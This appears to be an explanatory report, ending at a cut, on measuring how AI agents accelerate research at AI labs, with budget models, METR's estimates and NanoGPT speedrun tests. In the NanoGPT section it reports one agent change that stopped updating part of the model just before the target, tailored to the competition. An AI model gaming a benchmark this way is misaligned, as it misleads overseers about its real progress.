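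OpenAI's count of experiments is a slightly more relevant measure for a lab. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. But OpenAI's chip supply also grew significantly over that period, which would probably have led researchers to run more experiments anyway.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging means accepting code into the company's shared codebase, so the count excludes discarded drafts. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it. That timing makes AI the likely cause. However, Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

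Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Anthropic presumably would never have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the value of the fixes is what the company gained from having fewer errors, rather than four years of saved labor.

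Activity is also easy to raise on purpose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality. But developers can meet such a target by splitting one change into two, so the result is weak evidence of how much more the firm achieved.

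### Faster tasks

The factor of 52 comes from a test that Anthropic runs whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

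These numbers measure how fast the finished code runs, not how much faster Claude works than a person. They also depend on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have usually worked on a lab's real training code for years, so it has much less inefficiency left to remove. AlphaEvolve's 23% faster kernel, for instance, cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. Anthropic's test is more useful for comparing models, which improved on it by a very large amount in a single year.

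Anthropic also tested a kind of research judgement. It took sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers and Claude worked on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher began what turned out to be a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

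Models can beat researchers more easily at moments chosen because the researchers went wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on another 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates apply to Mythos Preview, letting it choose every next step would beat the researchers' own choices more than half the time only if the researchers were going wrong at more than two-thirds of those moments. Anthropic did not publish how often that happens, but it is hard to believe that its researchers are wrong so often. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, because a researcher can ignore a bad suggestion.

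Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging. OpenAI did not publish how long the interventions took, so the time saved is unclear.

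Anthropic used a stricter definition of success, requiring the agent to clearly complete the task without needing corrections. On its most open-ended tasks, the success rate as judged by Claude reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Both companies measured only the tasks that their staff chose to give agents. Success rates can therefore rise because people have learned what agents are good at, or stay flat because people give better agents harder work.

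Agents can also finish a task without producing something usable. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, examined code that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. An apparent tenfold speed-up may therefore be much smaller once the time spent fixing the result is counted.

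### More research output

Labs have mostly estimated research output by asking their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which makes the estimate more useful because it excludes easy extra work like the 800 fixes. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

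In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's use of an earlier staff survey, arguing that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and added that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

An earlier METR trial explains this last concern. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or disallowed AI use for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

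The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from before the rise of coding agents. In February 2026, METR published newer data showing that AI cut task time by about 18% among developers from the first trial and by about 4% among new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought they were probably too low, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks where it would have helped them most. Future trials will have the same problem, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

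Developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, even if the slowdown is not. A 2026 METR survey produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the Anthropic median of 4. The two surveys had different respondents, so the gap does not show that either is wrong. But if developers can misjudge whether AI sped them up or slowed them down on tasks they have just finished, the Anthropic median should not be taken literally.

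Objective measures are scarce, and the best ones come from ordinary software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Releasing software differs from research, but both require someone to decide what is worth finishing and check that it works.

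### From eight times the code to twice the output

Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to use economic theory to estimate researchers' output from the amount of code they merge. According to METR's summary, Kwa argues that under standard assumptions, eight times as much merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual Anthropic researcher can do.

A simple model shows how this can follow. Suppose that research output depends on the amount of code, $C$, and the amount of all other work, $W$:

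$$Y = C^{a}\,W^{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the share of research time that went to coding before AI. In this model, researchers whose coding gets faster keep spending the same share of their time on it, so they get more code and do as much other work as before. Output rises by a factor of $8^a$, which is more than 2 when $a$ is more than a third. The exponent reflects diminishing returns, because people write the most valuable code first and the rest adds less.

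The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024, apart from those diminishing returns. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, or people may merge code that they would once have considered not worth the trouble. If a line is now worth half as much, eight times the code is equivalent to only four times. This table gives the resulting gain in output:

| Share of time on coding before AI | Code worth 8 times as much | Worth 4 times as much | Worth 2 times as much |
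|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| One third | 2.0× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| One half | 2.8× | 2.0× | 1.4× |

The model above also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well additional code can make up for a shortage of everything else, is 1. If it were 0.5, a researcher who used to spend a third of their time coding would gain a factor of about 1.9 if faster coding freed time for other work, but only about 1.4 if that time went to directing agents and reading their code. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, so the lower figure may be more accurate for some teams.

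The data from Demirer, Musolff and Yang allow a rough check. If 2.8 times the coding activity goes with 1.3 times the releases, releases scale with activity to the power of about 0.25, and eight times the code would correspond to 1.7 times the output. This estimate applies a relationship measured in very different developers and uses the largest activity figure from those data. Anthropic's code figure also describes a typical engineer, whereas Kwa's conclusion is about researchers, who may write less code. On the other hand, the calculation ignores agents' help with work other than coding, such as reading logs.

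Kwa's conclusion is therefore plausible, but even if new code is nearly as useful as the old, a doubling requires researchers to have previously spent at least a third of their time coding. If new code is less useful, that share must have been larger. A gain of 1.3 to 2 times fits the code data at least as well and largely overlaps with the results of METR's survey.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

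Labs ultimately want better models, and model progress is the hardest of the four to link to automation. METR (2026) points out that capability scores are a lagging measure, since an improvement appears only once a finished model has it. Estimating how much of a trend comes from AI doing research also requires estimating how much came from human researchers and additional training compute.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.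 The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks to compare models over time. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

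METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

Experiment compute is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

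$$L^{0.55}\,E^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $E$ is research compute. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. If the lab doubles its research compute as well, progress doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain. After this correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below half.

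As a matter of history, AI deserves credit for those chips too, since Anthropic had a reason to buy them only because AI had made its researchers faster. But a lab deciding what to spend has to pay for the chips, and if it credits their whole effect to its agents, it will overestimate what the agents are worth.

Anthropic has described its speed-up from AI more cautiously in public than in private. In August 2026 it publicly reported a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told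 readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Evidence from other labs and outside indexes

Outside data did not immediately show the faster trend that Anthropic claimed. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) contrast Anthropic's benchmarking, in which its Mythos models set a new and higher trend, with Epoch AI's independent index, which had shown no recent speed-up as of August. Both could be right, because METR's data run later and a single company can speed up without changing the industry-wide trend, especially if it starts behind the leader. METR's lower figure for all developers also supports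 the second explanation.

Another common measure is the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. Anthropic says this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Fist and colleagues, using METR's data from January 2026, still give a doubling time of roughly seven months. Anthropic's three example models show no acceleration, though three are too few to establish a trend. Their task lengths rose from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that, which is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second.

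Google's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of research at Google DeepMind. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the lab's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

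A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu gave self-improvement much of the credit, and The News International also linked it to a faster launch schedule. More frequent launches do not necessarily mean faster progress, because a lab can release the same yearly improvement in smaller steps. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer evidence than was in the October report, but Google has published no later figure that would settle the question.

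Some of the gap may also reflect real differences between the labs. Anthropic may have integrated its agents into research more thoroughly, or it may have had more easy improvements left. Because METR has not done a comparable study of Google DeepMind, nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap comes from the labs and how much from the measurements.

### What a lab can infer about its own returns

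The evidence is fairly strong that research agents are worth using. Staff at several companies choose to use them heavily, the surveys consistently find a benefit, and METR's best estimate for Anthropic is a large acceleration caused mainly by AI. The size of the benefit is much less certain. A lab without good data of its own could reasonably plan for agents to multiply research output per person by 1.4 to 2, and for a smaller speed-up in model progress if its chip supply stays the same.

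These figures are a poor guide to whether a lab should build more tools. Nearly all of them compare work with AI to work without it, but a lab that builds no more tools can still use its latest general model and buy a coding agent. Suppose its researchers would produce 1.4 times as much with those as they would without AI, and 1.5 times as much if the lab also built more tools. The added tools would then raise output by about 7%, barely above the 6.7% that the lab with 100 researchers needed to break even on a six-month project. A survey that reported a speed-up of 1.5 would make the same project look far more worthwhile than it was.

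A difference of 7% is also very hard to measure. A lab could give a new tool to half its teams and compare how many useful results each half produces. If a team's output typically varies by 30% from month to month, the lab would need almost 300 team-months of data from each half to have a good chance of detecting the effect. With 50 teams, that would take about a year, and by then the next general model might have made the tool unnecessary.

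## Dividing a budget between AI agents and human researchers

A lab that already has research agents has to decide in every budget how much work to give them. It can base this decision on what agents and people produce now, without forecasting how long a new tool will stay useful.

### Equal marginal returns

The marginal return on agents is the extra progress that the next dollar spent on them would buy. If it is higher than the marginal return on human researchers, the lab should move money from people to agents. Agents tend to run out of easy work, so their marginal return falls as the lab spends more on them. The best split is where the two marginal returns are equal, because moving another dollar in either direction would gain nothing. If the first dollar spent on agents would buy less progress than the last dollar spent on people, the lab should spend nothing on agents.

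Average returns are easier to measure than marginal returns, but they can be misleading. Suppose a lab got 40 useful results from $2 million spent on agents and 60 from $6 million spent on people. Agents cost $50,000 per result and people cost $100,000, so the lab might decide to buy more agent time. But suppose the last $500,000 spent on agents produced only two results, while the last $500,000 spent on people produced four. Moving $500,000 from agents to people would gain about two results, even though agents cost half as much per result on average.

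### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, suggest why agents' returns fall so quickly. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but can reach only the lower apples, while a person picks slowly but can reach all of them.

Count all the undiscovered improvements to an algorithm as 1. Agents can find only a fraction $\lambda$ of them, which is the agents' reach. The lab spends $x_A$ on agents and $x_H$ on people. Agents find the improvements within their reach at a rate $r_A$ per unit of spending, and people find improvements of any kind at a rate $r_H$. The share that remains undiscovered is

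$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the improvements that both agents and people can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Because of the exponentials, each unit of spending yields the same proportion of the remaining improvements, so later units yield fewer.

The marginal return on each kind of spending is the rate at which it reduces this total:

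$$\text{agents: } \lambda r_A e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} \qquad \text{people: } r_H\left[\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}\right]$$

Setting the two equal and cancelling $e^{-r_H x_H}$ from both sides gives

$$\lambda\,(r_A - r_H)\,e^{-r_A x_A} = (1-\lambda)\,r_H$$

and solving for $x_A$ gives the most that the lab should spend on agents:

$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\!\left[\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H}-1\right)\right]$$

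The formula no longer includes spending on people, so this threshold is the same for any budget. The lab should spend all its money on agents up to the threshold and everything beyond it on people. The formula applies when $\lambda r_A > r_H$, meaning agents have the higher marginal return at the start. Otherwise, the whole budget should go to people.

Suppose agents can reach half of the improvements ($\lambda = 0.5$) and find them at a rate of 1, while people search at a rate of 0.1. The threshold is then $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units. This table compares three ways to spend a budget:

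| Budget | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone | Found with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 32% | 10% | 32% (all agents) |
| 2.2 units | 44% | 20% | 44% (all agents) |
| 5 units | 50% | 39% | 58% |
| 10 units | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 20 units | 50% | 86% | 91% |

At the threshold, agents have found an average of 20% of all the improvements per unit of spending, but their marginal return is only about 5.6% per unit, the same as for people. A lab that relied on the average would spend about 10 units on agents. The 7.8 units past the threshold would find only another 5.6% of the improvements, while people could have found another 30% for the same money.

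A better agent can raise or lower the threshold, depending on whether it has greater reach or works faster. Increasing its reach from 0.5 to 0.7 raises the threshold to $\ln 21$, or about 3.0 units. Doubling its speed for the same money, with its reach still at 0.5, lowers the threshold to about 1.5 units because the agent sooner finishes the work it can do. Even an agent with a reach of 0.95 would justify spending only 5.1 units before the lab paid people to look for the rest.

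### Running the agent again

If an agent finds something valuable for $1,000, running it again is unlikely to double the value. In the example above, agents find 44% of the improvements with the first 2.2 units spent on them and less than 5% with the next 2.2, because the first run has already found most of what they can reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026, agents could improve well-optimised algorithms by as much as a professional could in between a week and a month, but running the agents twice would not double that improvement.

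A new model with a longer reach makes it worth spending on agents again. Suppose the lab has spent its 2.2 units on the old agent and then gets one with a reach of 0.7. The new agent can find the few easy improvements that the old one missed and a further fifth of the original stock, which agents could not reach before. The lab should now spend another 2.0 units on agents before going back to paying people. This would yield another 22% of the original stock if people had found nothing in between. A lab therefore needs to redo the calculation whenever it gets a new model or a significantly better way to run an old one.

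In this account, each new AI model produces a one-time jump in progress. After the agents finish, people find the same proportion of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as before. In accounts where AI instead multiplies researchers' productivity, progress stays faster.

Evidence from Anthropic seems to conflict with this. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no strong diminishing returns at the company that would stop research from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But returns can diminish on every problem while a lab's total progress stays smooth. Cunningham and Shetty expect this because labs release models often, people's discoveries create new openings for agents, and agents help people with their work. The threshold is therefore best used for one agent working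 on one problem.

Agents' reach will also vary between problems. Cunningham and Shetty expect it to be short in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. They expect it to be longer in work such as improving prompts, where an agent can test many ideas cheaply.

### Expenditure horizon and cost saving

A lab can estimate an agent's reach indirectly by comparing what agents and people achieve for the same money. In July 2026, METR proposed doing this with an agent's expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which the agent and a person would make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person makes more on larger ones.

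The expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents working alone and people working alone do equally well, not the amount a lab should spend on agents. In the example with a reach of 0.5, the horizon is about 6.9 units, but the lab should stop paying for agents at 2.2 units.

METR's second measure, cost saving, is closer to what a lab needs. It is how much the agent saves by the time its marginal return has fallen to that of people. In the example, people would have needed 5.9 units to find what the agent found with 2.2, so the cost saving is 3.7 units. METR reports horizons instead because they are easier to explain and estimate.

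Once an agent outperforms people at every budget, it no longer has an expenditure horizon. METR notes that if agents did this on all the work that goes into a leading model, AI research would be automated by many definitions.

### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

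METR first estimated what people's progress had cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised the results by 58% because its estimates for the six records from the interviews were too low. Together, the two methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

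This estimate may well be too low. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and METR's figure leaves out the published research that inspired some records. One contributor estimated another 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours METR counted for each of the six records. METR also left out the contributors' chip costs, but these were only about $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

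METR then ran six AI models as agents, each starting from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including chip time. When a solution seemed to make progress, METR reran it at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance. These reruns showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were due to chance. The other four models made real progress, with expenditure horizons from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster.

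The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the background hours belong in the calculation, the true figure may lie between the last two rows.

Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks this was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips. It thinks better software around the agents could cut the cost, but doesn't expect this to change the horizons much, because the agents' progress levels off. A lab would still benefit from finding the same improvements with half the experiments, since that would increase the cost saving.

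Some of the gains were also unusable. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were fit to merge, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data and called most of the other changes "fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped updating part of the model just before the model reached the target, which is too closely tailored to this competition. At METR's price for human work, the usable gains were worth about $2,250 for Opus 4.8 and about $1,250 for GPT-5.5, so a lab that paid close to $10,000 for either run would have lost money.

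That loss comes partly from letting the agents run for so long. METR found that the gains of newer models rose by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, at least into the thousands of dollars. Suppose, as an illustration, that each doubling makes training 0.3% faster. The marginal return then matches that of people at $2,500 per 1% when the lab has spent

$$\frac{0.3 \times 2{,}500}{\ln 2} \approx \$1{,}100$$

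At that point, the next doubling would cost another $1,100 and produce a gain that people could provide for $750.

METR concludes that agents working alone had a minimal effect on NanoGPT's progress, because the horizons are tiny compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work behind the records. That comparison is a little unfair, since it sets a single run against two years of effort. METR estimates that people put in about $13,000 of work a month from January 2025 to April 2026, so $3,300 is about a week's work. If a new model contributed that much every two months, agents would add about an eighth to what people were doing, which would be useful but would not transform the competition.

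### Karpathy's autoresearch run

Agents found much more to improve in a less thoroughly optimised project. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which has an agent repeatedly change the training code of a small language model and test each change for about five minutes on one chip. According to Cunningham and Shetty, the agent tried roughly 700 changes over about two days and kept about 20. Together, the changes it kept cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy said that the improvements were real and that he had not found them by hand, but he did not consider them groundbreaking research.

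An 11% gain would be worth $27,500 at METR's price for human work on NanoGPT. But that price is for a program that dozens of people had already improved. Early in the speedrun, when contributors could still borrow well-known techniques, a 1% gain cost only about $200, so an 11% gain would be worth $2,200. The true value is uncertain, but the run was probably worth the money either way, because two days on one chip cost about $100 at $2 an hour, plus the agent's inference.

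The changes that worked included adjusting constants and even changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. A gain from a new seed may be luck that will not carry over to another model. Karpathy's agent was also doing work that people find tedious, which may be why these improvements were still available. By contrast, people working on NanoGPT invented Muon, a training method that cut training time by 21% and that developers of much larger models have since adopted. The AI-assisted records in the competition that Cunningham and Shetty describe each sped up training by only about 1%, through standard programming improvements.

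### How far these results apply

METR's horizons describe agents working alone, but researchers usually work with them. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, Fable 5 would save about $540 of labour on such a task, so it would be worth using if it cost up to $540 more to run than Opus 4.6.

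In the apple-picking model, spending on agents never makes people faster. When agents do make people faster, a lab should spend more on them than the model's formula gives. Agents can also slow people down, as METR found in its 2025 trial, so measuring the effect is safer than assuming it.

NanoGPT is also unusually convenient for agents because a full training run takes less than two minutes and produces a single number to improve. Agents seem to do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. A lab that divided its budget based on NanoGPT results would probably give agents too much of the work that depends on judgement.

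Training a model on NanoGPT itself could also make an agent look better than it would on an unfamiliar problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this. In earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, METR noticed that agents remembered improvements people had made later, so it discarded those results and started from a more recent record. None of the models showed any knowledge of later improvements when METR asked about them.

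The largest limitation may be the age of the models, since METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect, covers all three in a related competition that counts training steps instead of seconds. The baseline is 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of this gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and Fable 5 closed 82%.

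Newer models clearly get further on this problem, but their returns still diminish. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Whether those later days were worth paying for depends on what people would have charged to save 37 steps. Prime Intellect's results do not include such an estimate, so they cannot be converted into expenditure horizons. They also show only each model's best result, and the models may have rediscovered some improvements that people had already published.

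Agents have continued to improve since then. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on its performance on a budget-limited version of NanoGPT. METR's July horizons are therefore probably much too low for the best current models. The method is still useful, but a lab would have to repeat the test with its own agents and problems.

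### What a budget reveals about a lab's beliefs

Outsiders cannot run these tests inside a lab, but they may learn something from its spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab buys its research as cheaply as possible, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. Jones found the same relationship for machines and people.

The result follows from equal marginal returns. Suppose research output $R$ depends on inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as people, experiment compute and inference compute, and input $i$ has price $p_i$. At the lowest cost, a dollar buys the same extra research whichever input the lab spends it on, so for some constant $\mu$,

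$$p_i = \mu\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

Multiplying both sides by $X_i$ gives the lab's spending on that input. Dividing by total spending gives the input's share, $S_i$, and $\mu$ cancels:

$$S_i = \frac{p_i X_i}{\sum_j p_j X_j} = \frac{X_i\,\partial R/\partial X_i}{\sum_j X_j\,\partial R/\partial X_j}$$

If research has constant returns to scale, so that doubling every input doubles output, the sum at the bottom right equals $R$. The share is then

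$$S_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}\,\frac{X_i}{R}$$

which is the elasticity of research output to that input.

An outsider can check a model of research against a lab's budget. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to study Anthropic's acceleration, gives research compute an elasticity of 0.45. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving customers. If a fifth of that compute went to final training runs, research compute accounted for about 53% of the remaining $6.2 billion. Compute's share of actual research spending was probably higher, because "everything else" must include some costs unrelated to research. This suggests that Anthropic considered compute more important than Greenblatt's formula implies.

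The share of OpenAI's research compute used by coding agents increased 100-fold in six months, though the company has not disclosed the share itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the value of AI in research rose dramatically over that period. By the same cost-share rule, OpenAI at least acted as if agents had become far more important relative to its other uses of research compute.

A lab's budget reflects only what the lab believes, which may be wrong. If managers overestimate how much agents speed up research, they will spend too much on them, and an outsider who infers the elasticity from the budget will make the same error. In METR's own NanoGPT runs, experiments took up 70% to 90% of the spending, which would imply an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.9 if the agents had spent efficiently. METR thinks they did not, so the share mostly reflects how METR set up the test.

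The inference also fails if the lab cannot buy as much of an input as it wants at the market price, as often happens with chips. Suppose a lab spends half its research budget on chips and half on people, but would pay 50% above the market price for more chips. Chips then make up 60% of its inputs when valued at what they are worth to the lab, and this is a better estimate of their elasticity than 50%. Similarly, an outsider who values OpenAI's internal use of agents at customer prices will overestimate agents' share of the research budget if the company's own costs are lower.

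Assuming constant returns is a less serious problem. If doubling every input less than doubles research, the shares still measure the inputs' relative importance, but each input's elasticity is smaller than its share. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by treating $R$ as an index of research effort and accounting separately for how effort turns into better algorithms.

A lab's budget may lag behind a sudden improvement in agents, because labs cannot hire or dismiss researchers as quickly as they can reassign chips. A lab may also run agents partly to learn how to use them or to collect training data, so some of its spending on them is for future research. That spending will then look too high for what the agents produce today, even if the lab has judged their value correctly.

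The share of a budget spent on agents is also a poor measure of how good the agents are. In the apple-picking example, a lab with a budget of 5 units should spend 44% of it on agents, while a lab with 20 units should spend only 11%. Both labs have the same agent, but the richer one can afford to pay people to look for improvements the agent cannot find.

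## What automation cannot speed up

Even a lab with unlimited research agents would need chips to test ideas, people to judge the results, and data and time to train models. Any of these can become a bottleneck that limits total progress no matter how much the others grow. Knowing which one limits progress most helps a lab decide where to spend its next dollar.

### The ceiling on partial automation

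How much a bottleneck limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how well other inputs can make up for a shortage. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of chips, a lab that minimizes its costs will use $\sigma$% more chips per researcher. When $\sigma$ is 0, the lab needs chips and people in fixed proportions, so extra chips are useless without extra people. When $\sigma$ is between 0 and 1, extra chips help only up to a ceiling, which disappears when $\sigma$ is 1 or more.

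The same measure, $\sigma$, applies to substitution between tasks. Suppose agents have taken over half of a lab's research tasks, AI labour is unlimited, and the researchers who did those tasks move to the other half, which then gets twice as much human labour. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, output can at most double. If $\sigma$ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, output can rise by a factor of about 5.9.

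The ceiling comes from the way Tadepalli combines the work done on each task, $r(i)$, into total research output:

$$R = \left(\int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so tasks with unlimited AI labour add nothing to the integral. If agents have automated a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, only the remaining $1-\alpha$ count. A staff of $L$ researchers can put $L/(1-\alpha)$ into each of those, which gives

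$$R_{\max} = \left[(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Output without any automation is $L$, so automating half the tasks can multiply it by at most $2^{1/(1-\sigma)}$. This table gives the ceiling for other cases:

| Share of tasks automated | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ | $\sigma = 0.83$ |
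|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.1× | 5.4× |
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 5.9× | 59× |
| 75% | 4× | 16× | 35× | 3,500× |

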